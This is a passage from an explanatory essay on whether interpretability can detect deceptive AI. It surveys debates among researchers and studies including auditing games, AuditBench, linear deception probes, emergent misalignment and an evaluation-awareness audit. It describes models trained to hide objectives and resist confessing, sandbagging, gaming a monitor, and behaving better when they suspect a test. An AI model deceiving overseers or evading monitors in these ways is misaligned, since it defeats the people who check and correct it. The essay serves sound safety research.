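Nanda called this "a compelling point" but didn't accept that interpretability needs 99%. He thought most of the difference between the two models lay in a few places where GPT-4 gets something right and GPT-3.5 gets it wrong, so researchers might be able to concentrate on those. He also suspected that the experiments caused some of the missing performance, because swapping activations can put a model into a state it would never normally reach. One test proposed in this exchange was to find a task that small models can't do, then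 look for a circuit that preserves 80% of a large model's advantage on it. The sceptics expected him to fail, and Nanda wasn't very optimistic either.

### How long would the explanation be?

Greenblatt also estimated that a full explanation could be at most 1,000 times shorter than the model. For a model with a trillion parameters (its adjustable numbers), he got "at least" 100 million words, or 200,000 pages. His figures work out if each parameter counts as one bit:

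- 1 trillion bits ÷ 1,000 = 1 billion bits
- 1 billion bits ÷ 10 bits per word = 100 million words
- 100 million words ÷ 500 words per page = 200,000 pages

Developers often store each parameter in 16 bits, which would make the explanation 1.6 billion words long, or 3.2 million pages. It could be shorter, because many of those bits may do nothing useful, or longer, because the estimate assumes compression by a factor of 1,000, the most that Greenblatt thought likely.

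A large team could read either version. One person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need a little over three years for the short one and about 53 years for the long one. AI systems could also write the explanation and search it for the relevant passages. The harder problem is that readers who each understand their own chapter may still miss something that appears only when the chapters are combined.

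The sceptics in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* thought this would be a problem even for a perfect explanation. Suppose researchers turned a model into a huge program in which every variable had a clear meaning and every part made sense on its own. Unless the program was very neatly organised, its parts might still interact in unforeseen ways that amounted to scheming. The sceptics doubted that this kind of evidence would ever reduce the odds of deceptive alignment more than tenfold, even if the field went well. If an auditor initially thought a model was 20% likely to be deceptive, a tenfold reduction in the odds would leave her at about 2.4%, which would be useful to know but falls well short of showing that the model is safe.

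### Bushnaq's case for a simpler description

Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher then at Apollo Research, debated Segerie on September 23, 2023. In the transcript, *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*, he calls most published interpretability work "very, very bad" and says it was of basically no practical use at the time. The only network he would say researchers had probably reverse engineered was a small one that Nanda studied, which does modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces). But he blamed this on the field's choice of units, and thought good reverse engineering was quite feasible.

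Bushnaq compares the usual approach to recording the transistors in a laptop and asking which of them is the "Safari transistor". No transistor belongs specifically to the web browser. Someone who first worked out how transistor states correspond to program instructions would find separate programs that hardly interact, each made of functions that make sense on their own. Bushnaq thinks neurons are like the transistors, and that researchers need a mathematical way to translate them into something more like code, which would describe exactly the same behaviour more simply.

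Bushnaq expects a simpler description to exist because neural networks work on data they have never seen. A polynomial with 175 billion parameters, as many as GPT-3 has, could fit a huge amount of internet text, but it would fail on new sentences because it would only have stored its data. Since GPT-3 does work on new sentences, he infers that the algorithm inside it must be much shorter than its list of weights.

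He supports this with singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics that explains why networks with so many parameters don't just memorise. The Bayesian information criterion, a standard formula for comparing statistical models, penalises a model for every parameter it has. It assumes that each setting of the parameters gives a different function, which is false for neural networks. For example, if the model is y = a × b × x and the right answer is y = 6x, any a and b whose product is 6 will work, such as 1 and 6 or 2 and 3. These pairs form a curve, which is one dimension of freedom, so the corrected formula subtracts one parameter and treats the model as only as complex as one with a single parameter. Large networks have an enormous amount of this freedom, so the solutions that training finds can be far simpler than the parameter count suggests.

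Segerie called this "probably one of the best arguments for the feasibility of interpretability" he had heard, but objected that a short description might still be incomprehensible to humans. He also suggested that a chess program might have memorised many endgames, as strong players do, and that these would have no short description. Bushnaq replied that memorised facts are the easy part, because researchers can treat them as a database and concentrate on how the network decides what to look up.

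The objection about human understanding is harder to answer. One commenter pointed out that a network's effective size might fall from a trillion parameters to 100 million and still be far too large for a person to understand. That is slightly smaller than GPT-2 small, which researchers had explained only in fragments. Bushnaq himself admits to a "leap of faith" in assuming that the simple description will look like an algorithm a person could follow step by step.

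Researchers can at least test whether the theory measures complexity correctly. Vaintrob reports that it did so very precisely for networks that do modular addition, whose algorithm is already known. A commenter on his post was less convinced about large models, because the evidence Vaintrob cited for them came from simplified networks without the non-linear steps that real ones use.

Segerie and Bushnaq also disagreed about whether the recovered algorithm would improve safety. Segerie returned to the gun example, saying that a function triggered by the sight of a gun could serve either attack or defence, however well the code was annotated. Bushnaq didn't expect to find a "lying component" either, since a model probably has general skills for dealing with people that it can also use to lie. He wanted to find out what a goal looks like inside a network and how training produces it, so that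 developers could eventually build models with the goals they intended. His plan therefore avoids Segerie's objection to enumerative safety, but it requires a science of goals that doesn't exist yet. Segerie doubted that models would have a single clear goal to find, and they didn't resolve the disagreement.

### Checking a model at the right scale

In *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, Vaintrob compares a network with a bridge, relying on an idea from physics called the separation of scales. The details of the bridge's crystals affect the large structure only through a few quantities, such as heat and strain. If networks work similarly, simple components like induction heads would sit at one level, grammar and chess positions at a higher one, and perhaps the basic elements of logical thinking above those.

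Deception would belong to one of the higher levels, where Vaintrob thinks it is plausible that only a couple of behaviours are active for each token the model writes. A monitor could then check every token with little compute. He adds that nobody would need to prove that the levels are separate, because a safety technique that depends on an unproven assumption still helps if the assumption is true.

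He also gives reasons to doubt that ordinary training would produce a network whose deception no tool could detect. Although cryptography implies that someone could build one, trained networks are a special kind of program because training has to be able to produce them. He compares this to computer code, where nobody can prove how programs in general will behave, but engineers have verified complicated ones, including versions of the Linux operating system's core. He also thinks almost all safety experts would agree that a friendly superhuman AI with access to the training process could guarantee the safety of a much smaller model. If so, the necessary methods exist in principle, and the question is whether people will find them in time.

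Vaintrob's "plausible myths" are enough to answer the claim that interpretability can't work. But the bridge analogy is weakest where safety matters most, because steel isn't subject to a process that searches for ways round the engineer's calculations. Segerie worries that optimisation may find dangerous combinations of parts that look harmless separately. If those combinations span several of Vaintrob's levels, a monitor at one level could miss them.

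### How much do current explanations cover?

The most direct test of an SAE is to run the original model with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the real activations. Bushnaq has estimated that doing this at a single layer usually makes a language model perform like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. In the best result he knew of, from an SAE that OpenAI trained on GPT-4 with 16 million dictionary entries, the fraction was about a tenth. By the invented numbers in the table, that SAE would recover 98.5% of the loss, so researchers can report a high percentage even when the reconstruction sets the model back by most of its training compute. A circuit that runs through several layers needs several SAEs, and their errors can add up.

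Circuit tracing, which Anthropic published in March 2025, produces a diagram of the features that lead a model to its answer on a single prompt. Anthropic said the diagrams gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts it tried. That is a big advance on explaining how GPT-2 small handles one kind of sentence, but a safety case would also have to account for the other three quarters.

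Later that year, OpenAI researchers changed the model instead of the tool. They trained small language models in which nearly all the weights are zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. The circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. This supports the view that some of the complexity in networks comes from how people train them. But such models need far more computing power to train and run than ordinary models of the same ability, so the method can't yet explain the systems that companies sell.

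Besides performing poorly, an explanation can describe the wrong thing. Commenting on the dialogue by Greenblatt and colleagues, Bushnaq imagines a network that draws animals. Its first half turns the request into 50 numbers for properties such as size, furriness and tail length, and its second half draws whatever those numbers describe. If researchers trained an SAE on the second half, it would probably find features for "giraffe" and "elephant", although that half of the network has no concept of either. If someone set the 50 numbers by hand to suit a unicorn, the second half would draw a unicorn. The SAE would have found patterns in the requests and missed the variables the network uses.

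The blogger nostalgebraist replied that language models differ from this network because they do a huge number of tasks, with only about one active at a time. An SAE's dictionary is too small to hold 1,000 specific entries for every task, so the SAE may do better to learn the 50 properties. Experiments are needed to determine which it learns.

One such experiment is to train an SAE on a network with random weights. The network has learned nothing, so any sensible features must come from the text. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, reported in the same comments that he and his collaborators had tried this with a small language model called Pythia-70m. Most of the SAE's features showed no obvious pattern, and the most interesting ones responded to a single word, such as "man". The SAE for the trained network gave much better features, which suggests that SAEs pick up things that models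 learn.

A later study found that SAEs could appear to interpret random networks too. People compared it to an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a careless analysis seemed to show it responding to pictures. According to a reply in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, other interpretability researchers considered the result valid but thought the automated system for labelling features explained part of it. Greenblatt had noticed in 2023 that Anthropic's automated scores were similar for trained and random networks, perhaps because features that respond to one word are easy to label. A high score from such a system is therefore weak evidence that anyone has understood a model, unless the system gives random networks low scores.

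### Can partial understanding be enough?

These figures are far below what enumerative safety would need, but some researchers never expected to need that much. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing results with SAEs and turned to less ambitious goals. Marks responded that he had long doubted whether exhaustive explanations would be much more valuable than rough ones. He argued that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, "shitty, vague interpretability should already be useful". He was happy to treat SAEs as a fancy way of sorting activations into clusters that have some connection to how the model works.

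Marks gives the example of a classifier that guesses people's jobs from short biographies. If all the professors in its training data are men and all the nurses are women, it may learn to rely on gender. The usual remedy is to collect examples in which gender and job don't match. Without using any such examples, Marks and his colleagues looked at the features the classifier was using and removed those that seemed to be about gender. They didn't have to understand the rest of the network. Marks later acknowledged that deleting certain words from the text also worked well, so the task was easier than he had thought.

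Marks and Segerie disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Marks thinks perhaps only 35% of interpretability's expected value comes from finding problems nobody anticipated, which is what a complete list of features was supposed to do. He thinks most of the rest comes from dealing with a known problem when the data needed to isolate it is missing. Nanda has also lowered his ambitions. In a July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, he no longer hoped to reverse engineer models fully and saw mechanistic interpretability as one useful tool among many. He had gone from expecting a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal".

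## Can interpretability catch a model that deceives its overseers?

An auditor who only wants to know whether a model is deceiving her doesn't need to explain all of it. Nanda's longlist suggested that she might find out by examining scattered parts of the model. Segerie, who regarded deception as the main motivation for interpretability, didn't see how this would work. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, he imagined reverse engineering a random circuit, such as the one GPT-2 small uses to choose "Mary" over "John", and saw nothing in it that would help detect deception. Circuits involved in deceiving or modelling other people would be a more sensible choice, but he doubted that even studying every circuit would be enough.

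### Hubinger's eight levels

Segerie relied on Hubinger's 2022 *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* to show how far the field had to go. Hubinger sorts the goals of interpretability into eight levels, roughly in order of difficulty. He calls a goal "best-case" if researchers can choose which part of the model to study, and "worst-case" if they have to determine whether something exists anywhere in it. For example, "What does this attention head do?" is a best-case question, while "Does any part of this model plan to escape oversight?" is a worst-case one. He uses "deceptive" to describe a model that is deceptively aligned, not just one that can lie.

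| Level | What researchers could do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Understand most of the important parts of a finished model, taken one at a time |
| 2 | Explain why those parts developed during training |
| 3 | Train a model on a tool's verdict about one part, and still trust the verdict |
| 4 | Tell whether a property exists anywhere in a model that isn't hiding it |
| 5 | Explain how such a property developed |
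| 6 | Train such a property in or out of a non-deceptive model, and trust the result |
| 7 | Detect deception, and how it developed, in a model that is trying to evade the tools |
| 8 | Train the deception away |

Hubinger thinks level 7 is harder than level 6 because interpretability tools have to withstand a model that may be as clever as the people inspecting it. At level 6 they have to withstand gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights in small steps during training, which is simple enough that researchers might learn to follow each step. He admits there are reasons to think level 6 is harder, since gradient descent changes the model's internals directly and training uses far more computing power than the model gets when it runs. But a deceptive model might need only a simple policy, such as acting aligned until something very strange happens and then reconsidering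 everything. It could follow this policy without knowing how its weights encode its thoughts. Hubinger compares this to a person learning to beat a lie detector, and guesses that people could beat any detector we can build today, even one that used a brain scanner.

This also makes the middle levels less useful than they look. A level 4 tool is reliable only on models that aren't deceptive, so an auditor would have to rule out deception before trusting its results.

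Segerie wrote that only levels 7 and 8 offer some way to combat deception, that the field had reached level 2, and that it had already run into negative results at level 4. His summary leaves out a possible shortcut suggested by Hubinger, which is to use level 6 tools to check for something that deception requires, instead of for deception itself. For example, a model that never plans far ahead has little reason to behave well now in order to get its way later. If developers could guarantee a short planning horizon throughout training, they might prevent deception without ever having to detect it in a model that is trying to hide it. The plan fails if deception can arise some other way, and Hubinger notes that a model with a short horizon might still cooperate with future versions of itself. Level 6 was also a long way off in 2023, so the shortcut does little to answer Segerie's criticism.

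Hubinger thought researchers could work on level 4 immediately, through auditing games, without finishing the earlier levels first. Much of the later evidence has come from games of this kind.

### When the model isn't thinking about deception

Another of Segerie's arguments, also taken from Hubinger, would apply even to an excellent interpretability tool. A deceptively aligned model doesn't have to be thinking about deception when someone inspects it. It may have worked out that pleasing its overseers is generally a good way to gain influence without having a specific plan to betray them, just as a robot that cleans a factory has no plan for what to do if it ended up in a jungle. An auditor who reads the model's activations while it fixes a bug may find only thoughts about the bug.

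The model's tendency to betray its overseers would still have to exist somewhere in the weights, but only as a response to a situation that hasn't come up. The easiest way to find it might be a behavioural test that creates that situation, for instance by offering the model a fake chance to copy itself to another computer. Interpretability could still help by showing whether the model had noticed that the chance was fake.

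Segerie also cites doubts about what an audit would achieve if it worked. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, argued that if the model is fine, it would have been fine without the audit. If it is dangerous, the company shelves it, and a less careful company may release something similar. Charlie Steiner added that when a model fails an audit, the result helps directly only if the developers understand their mistake well enough to fix it, because another model trained the same way doesn't have an independent chance of being safe. Shah's argument seems too simple, because a well-documented case of deception might make other companies more careful if they believed the audit.

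### Hubinger's reply

In the comments on *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Hubinger complained that Segerie had quoted his view that detecting deception with interpretability is very hard, but not his view that methods that avoid interpretability are "even harder". Segerie had listed several of these, including attempts to provoke bad behaviour with unusual inputs, checks for inconsistent answers, and small-scale demonstrations of deception. Hubinger supported such studies, but said that studying deception doesn't show how to discourage it. He was also sceptical about monitoring a model's written reasoning, since the model need not write its deception down legibly. With interpretability, developers might be able to select directly for the kinds of thinking they want.

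Hubinger and Segerie could both be right about how hard interpretability is. Even if every method is poor, it may make sense to invest in the best one, so the dispute depends on how the methods compare. Hubinger gave reasons why the alternatives to interpretability might fail against a capable deceiver, but in 2023 no one had tested them against interpretability on the same models.

### A game with a hidden objective

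Such a test needs a model with a secret that the testers already know. A model that researchers have deliberately given a dangerous trait is called a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study. In the AXRP podcast interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), Hubinger says that Anthropic builds them partly to test safety measures.

Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, from March 2025, describes the best-known auditing game. One group of researchers gave a model the objective of exploiting flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. They trained it on invented documents about these flaws, including a preference for recipes containing chocolate, and then trained it to keep the objective secret. Four other teams had to find out what was wrong with the model. Three had its weights and training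 data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only prompt the model, and it failed.

This was a much harder test than explaining how GPT-2 picks a name, and some of the successful auditors used SAEs. But those teams could also search the training data, which contained the documents about the flaws. A company auditing its own model would also have this data, so the set-up is realistic, but it doesn't show how much interpretability contributed to the teams' success. The same paper also introduced a method that doesn't use the model's internals. The auditor has the model write the user's next message, and in that role it may reveal things it has learned to conceal as an assistant.

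The UK's AI Security Institute later ran a game in which auditors looked for models that deliberately underperformed on tests. Black-box access again wasn't enough to find them, but that doesn't show that interpretability can.

### Fifty-six models with secrets

A game with four teams and one model can't show which tools work, and nobody can play again once they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent and built 56 models for it to investigate. Each was a copy of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or cheating on programming tests. Half of the models learned their behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and half from documents that described it.

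The researchers then trained all the models not to confess. They trained half of the models only to imitate answers that revealed nothing, and the other half with both imitation and a penalty for confessing. Adding the penalty made the models better at keeping their secrets.

The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most trials it had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each trial, and Sheshadri and colleagues counted the trial as a success if any guess was right. They ran 16 trials for every combination of model and tool.

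| Extra tool | Uses internals? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | No | 53.2% |
| Choosing how the answer begins, with a helper model | No | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated behavioural auditor | No | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

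The three best tools relied on a helper model that wrote a wide range of prompts and ran them all. Without it, the same techniques did no better than chatting. Honesty steering did the most harm, because the steered models often produced false confessions and the agent wasted time investigating them.

Other interpretability tools did better, but their success depended on how the researchers trained the model. On models that learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession, the five internal tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that learned from demonstrations, with the same weaker training, the tools made hardly any difference. On models with the stronger training, they lowered the agent's success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

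That last result fits poorly with the argument that interpretability is needed because a model can learn to fake its answers. The stronger training taught the models to give better false answers, so tools that bypass the answers should have gained an advantage. Black-box tools also did badly on the hardest models, which had learned from demonstrations and received the penalty. No tool of any kind raised the success rate on those models by more than 2.1 points. But on models that had learned from documents, the raw-text method still succeeded 82.6% of the time after the stronger training.

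Interpretability did help in some cases. One model was sceptical about regulating AI, but showed it only when discussing specific laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 trials by chatting with the model, and in 8 with an SAE, which turned up features for AI governance and criticism of government. It succeeded in 14 trials with an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words, and in 15 with each of two black-box tools.

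None of the internal tools helped with a model that praised Anthropic researchers' work whatever its quality and behaved normally with everyone else. All of these tools except steering took their readings from 50 general prompts. If none of those prompts involved an Anthropic researcher, the tools may have had little to detect, which is the problem Segerie described. The agent got the clue it needed when the model generated user messages that claimed to come from Anthropic employees.

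Sheshadri and colleagues also found that an agent could have the right evidence and not understand it. One model cheated at programming tests by writing in the expected answers. The SAE showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for cheating. Some of the poor results may therefore be due more to the agent than to the tools, and a more capable agent might do better.

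But the scoring was generous. A real auditor can't make ten accusations and claim success if only one is right. Every model in the benchmark also had a secret, so the success rates don't measure how often the agent would wrongly accuse a model that had none.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) looks more closely at how the choice of test model affects the result. An agent searched for gender and race biases planted in clinical models. It had 15 turns, and each use of an interpretability tool took two of them. Among the models with a gender bias, those that had kept more of the original model's conversational ability revealed less about the bias through one of these tools (correlation −0.40). So a tool might look good partly because clumsy training has left traces. But among the models with a race bias, those that were more accurate at their task revealed more (correlation 0.49), so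 there is no simple rule for making a fair test.

### Probes for deception

The tests so far involved finding out what a model's secret was. A monitor has the narrower task of flagging deceptive answers when the model gives them. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, tried this in early 2025 with linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B. Its researchers trained a probe on simple contrasts, such as the model's activations when told to be honest and when told to lie. They then tested it on more realistic cases, including one where the model hid an illegal share trade from its manager.

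"Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes" reports that a probe caught 95–99% of deceptive responses when its threshold was set to raise a false alarm on 1% of ordinary chats. The paper calls probes promising, but not yet good enough to be a robust defence.

One reason is the number of false alarms. Suppose a model gives a million answers and 100 of them are deceptive. The probe would catch at least 95 of them, but it would also flag about 10,000 honest answers, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real. A company could still use it to choose which answers to check with a slower and more expensive method. Nanda likes probes for this kind of role. He told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert" to them, and described them as simple and boring but effective.

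### Misbehaviour that nobody planted

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained GPT-4o on narrow sets of bad answers, such as insecure code or incorrect health advice. The resulting models also gave malicious answers in unrelated conversations.

The researchers used an SAE to compare activations before and after this training. One feature that had become more active, which they called a "toxic persona" feature, responds in ordinary text to quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding the feature's direction to the original model made it misbehave, and suppressing it in the misaligned models made them behave better. A few hundred good examples were also enough to retrain a misaligned model to behave well.

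This is better evidence than a probe's score because it includes steering. It also shows that a tool can find a cause nobody put there on purpose. But these models misbehaved openly, so they weren't deceptively aligned. The researchers also knew which ones were bad before they looked inside, whereas someone checking a deceptive model would have no bad answers to start from.

### What counts as deception?

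A detector needs to work on strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers lack the examples they would need to test such a detector. Bilal Chughtai had worked on Apollo's probes, so the criticism came partly from an insider.

Research on animals offers a way to classify deception. A stick insect misleads predators just by its shape. An opossum plays dead in response to a threat, but does so by instinct. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets it outside, without any idea of what its owner believes. A poker player chooses to bluff because of what she expects her opponent to think. Only the bluff is clearly strategic, and strategic deception is the kind that worries safety researchers.

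Many test models could be more like the dog. Sleeper agents may just be carrying out a conditioned response to their trigger. Smith and colleagues also discuss a model that summarised loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in its summaries. It learned to describe applicants from the other countries more critically, which fooled the monitor. It may have planned this, or it may have picked up a habit of writing harsher summaries for some applicants. Smith and colleagues guess it was a habit, because the task was so narrow.

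Researchers can try to distinguish deception from habit by changing what the model believes about its audience. If a dog keeps whining at an owner who obviously doesn't believe it, that suggests a habit. Researchers could similarly tell a loan model that its monitor is off and check whether its summaries change. Each example takes careful work, and a detector needs many examples.

Role-play causes another difficulty. Chatbots rarely deceive people by default, so researchers often put them in a story that encourages deception, as Apollo did. The model may then be trying to deceive someone, or just following an instruction to play a liar. Prompts can also seem to change what a model believes, so a model that contradicts something it said in another conversation may be sincere both times. A probe trained on these cases could detect acting, or the presence of an instruction to lie, instead of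 deception.

A broader definition of deception would mostly cover behaviour that researchers can already catch. Excessive flattery misleads people, for example, but developers can measure it from a model's answers and train it away. Smith and colleagues focus on strategic deception because a model that practises it may be working against those methods. Interpretability is therefore most valuable for detecting strategic deception, but nobody has reliable examples of it.

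This limits negative results as well as positive ones. If a detector flags none of a company's released models, the models may all be honest, or the detector may miss real deception. Its score on model organisms would settle this only if they resembled real deceptive models. The same community also builds both the tools and the model organisms, with the same ideas about what deception looks like, so a kind of deception that the tools miss may well be one that nobody thought to build into a model organism.

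Sheshadri and colleagues say of their own models that narrow training seems to change a small and fairly readable part of the network, so behaviour that developed gradually over the whole of training could be harder to find. That would make current results too optimistic. But a real deceiver might be easier to catch in some ways, because it would have to keep track of its overseers, and a model with a planted habit doesn't. Without a confirmed case of a real deceiver, nobody can say which effect is larger.

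### An audit before release

Anthropic audited Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model released in September 2025 that nobody had built to deceive. During tests, the model sometimes wrote that it seemed to be in a test, so its good behaviour might have been partly a response to being watched.

According to the model's system card (the safety report released with it), Anthropic's researchers looked for internal representations of the model's suspicion that it was being tested, suppressed them with steering, and reran the tests. The model misbehaved somewhat more often under some of these interventions, so the ordinary tests had made it look slightly better behaved than it was. Anthropic still considered it better aligned than its earlier models.

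The audit used the model's internals to improve a behavioural test. It wasn't designed to read a secret goal from the activations, and it didn't uncover one. This is less than was promised in the 2023 theories, but it addresses a weakness that black-box testers find hard to fix, because a model that can recognise their tests may recognise improved versions too. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, cited this work as a case where simple steering did better than more complex methods.

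Steering a model by changing its activations can also impair it, and it may then misbehave only because it is confused. Testing the method on a model whose hidden behavior is already known helps with this problem. In 2025, Hua, Qin and colleagues trained a model to add optional notes to its code only when it thought it was being tested. Steering made it write code as it would for a real user, even when the prompt contained clues that it was in a test. This supports Anthropic's method, though a habit of annotating code is very different from a plan to deceive.

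### Why Nanda stopped expecting reliability

By 2025 Nanda no longer believed that interpretability could provide highly reliable protection against deception, and he explained why in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*. The usual argument for interpretability, which he once accepted, is that an AI can fake its answers much more easily than its thoughts. He now thought that people who made this argument were holding black-box methods to a standard that interpretability couldn't meet either.

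Some of Nanda's reasons for doubt concern the tools, which miss some features and mislabel others. Researchers also can't easily measure their progress, because they have no correct answer to compare an explanation with. Other reasons concern the models, which Nanda suspects contain some tidy mechanisms along with many special cases and half-learned habits. He guesses that deception belongs to the tidy part, but he isn't sure. A clever AI might also learn to arrange its computations so that the tools can't read them.

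He thinks it is especially hard to show that a model is not deceptive. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is deceptive, and her tool raises an alarm for 60% of deceptive models and 1% of honest ones. If the tool raises an alarm, the chance of deception rises to 87%. If it doesn't, the chance falls only to about 4%, which is still too high to trust the model with anything important. To get the chance down to 0.1%, she would need a tool that missed only about one deceptive model in 100. She would also have to verify that miss rate, and there are no confirmed deceptive models to test the tool on.

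Nanda concedes most of what Segerie said about guarantees, but he doesn't accept that auditing for deception is pointless. He thinks no current method, black-box or otherwise, offers high reliability (something like a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe) against an AI far smarter than people, so he recommends combining several imperfect ones. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of deceptive actions. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of those actions get past both, but if they always miss the same ones, the second adds nothing. Interpretability could therefore be worth having even if it is no more accurate than the alternatives, as long as it fails in different cases. Nanda also hopes it will help explain odd behaviour, because researchers can use other methods to check an idea they got from a model's internals.

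He is less certain about the long run. He says that he can't predict what huge numbers of AI researchers might discover, and that methods would still be valuable if they only worked on systems below superhuman level.

Some commenters on *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* thought it was too favorable to black-box methods. One worried that these methods look good because researchers haven't done much to polish what their model organisms say. Companies train their chatbots much more heavily to sound friendly, so in a commercial model the internals might be a better guide than the answers. AuditBench gives some reason to doubt this, since internal tools did no better when the models had stronger training against confession, but a company's training is far more extensive.

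Another commenter argued that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hiding in the rest. A reply cited Greenblatt and colleagues' dialogue to point out that explanations fall far short of that level. Nanda also worried that an SAE's reconstruction might carry over things nobody had noticed.

A third commenter doubted that evidence from a model's internals would convince anyone else that the model was deceptive. A company might have to delay a profitable product because of an SAE feature whose label was a guess, and it would probably want to see the model do something wrong first. Interpretability can help find such behavior by suggesting where to look. With the model that disliked AI regulation, the agent used the SAE's clues to choose its questions and then got the model to show its bias.

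## Do cheaper methods do the same job?

In the AuditBench experiments, an agent with well-written prompts found more hidden behaviours than an agent with interpretability tools. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Segerie expected prompting, behavioural tests or ordinary training to outperform interpretability almost everywhere. He discusses a 2020 study that found the neurons responsible for an image classifier's biases and deleted them, and asks what would have happened if someone had just added pictures of black women to the training data.

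Researchers can test this claim by giving both kinds of method the same task. In 2023 they had rarely done so.

### Casper's demand for baselines

Segerie began his investigation by rereading the *Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, a series of 2023 posts by the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper. Casper complained that practitioners hardly used interpretability tools, and that the field judged its results more generously than other fields judged theirs. Segerie illustrates the second point with a 2023 paper that found strings of text that made leading chatbots ignore their safety training. Its method didn't involve interpreting the models' internals. Segerie thought the safety community would have been wildly excited if interpretability researchers had produced the same result by studying those internals.

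On May 5, 2024, Casper applied his standard to Anthropic's next paper on SAEs by making ten predictions about what it would achieve and giving each a probability. The paper, which led to Golden Gate Claude, came out later that month. In *EIS XIII* (2024), he judged that it had done three of the ten things and gave it a score of −0.74. The score is effectively the number of successes minus the sum of his probabilities, so he had expected about 3.74 successes.

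He gave Anthropic credit for finding features relevant to safety, but not for competitively finding and removing a harmful behaviour, because it hadn't compared its method with others. In the comments he proposed a test in which researchers would take a list of changes, chosen before anyone looked at the features, and make them with both SAEs and rival methods such as fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples). One reader replied that outsiders could run some of these comparisons themselves, but couldn't find out whether SAEs work on very large models.

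Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind had given a different reason for practical tests in a comment on Segerie's post. He didn't necessarily expect interpretability to beat existing methods yet, but he said a practical task "keeps you honest" because a researcher who has misunderstood the model will fail at it.

### SAEs against ordinary probes

In March 2025, Shah's colleagues on DeepMind's interpretability team reported how well SAEs did on such a task. The task was to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request missing from the training examples, such as jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training).

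An ordinary linear probe detected harmful requests nearly perfectly, even when the requests were of a new kind, and classifiers restricted to a few SAE features did clearly worse. The team had hoped the restriction would help, because an ordinary probe can use every number in the activations and so may pick up accidental patterns in its training examples. A feature that stood for "harmful request" should work on new kinds of request too. Training the SAEs on chat data closed about half of the performance gap. The team then gave basic SAE research a lower priority.

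Sam Marks thought this was a poor test of SAEs. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not help, because the experiment mainly tested whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on only a few concepts. He would rather have a person read the features and throw out the irrelevant ones. Nanda replied that he had changed his mind because of several failures, including attempts to make models forget things. He would have been happy if SAEs had come close to the probe. Because the gap was so large, he suspected that the SAEs had missed the right concept, or perhaps that the model has no single concept of harmful intent.

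Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They used 113 datasets and tried conditions in which SAEs might be expected to help, such as very few examples, wrong labels, or test data unlike the training data. For each dataset, they picked the classifier that did best on a validation set. They then tested whether having SAE classifiers to choose from, as well as standard ones, improved the results. SAE classifiers did best on some datasets, but adding them brought no consistent improvement. SAEs could also expose misleading correlations in the data, but the team got similar results with simple methods.

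### Five hundred concepts

SAEs were supposed to steer models as well as detect concepts, and *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both. It took 500 concepts from the feature labels in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. This choice should have favoured the SAEs. A language model then wrote example texts containing each concept.

The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so guessing scores 0.5. In the steering test, the model had to work the concept into answers to unrelated instructions. An AI judge gave each answer three marks of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three marks, so marks of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero.

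The table shows averages over two layers of each of two models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters.

| Method | Detection (0–1) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, which learns one direction for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
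| SAE feature chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

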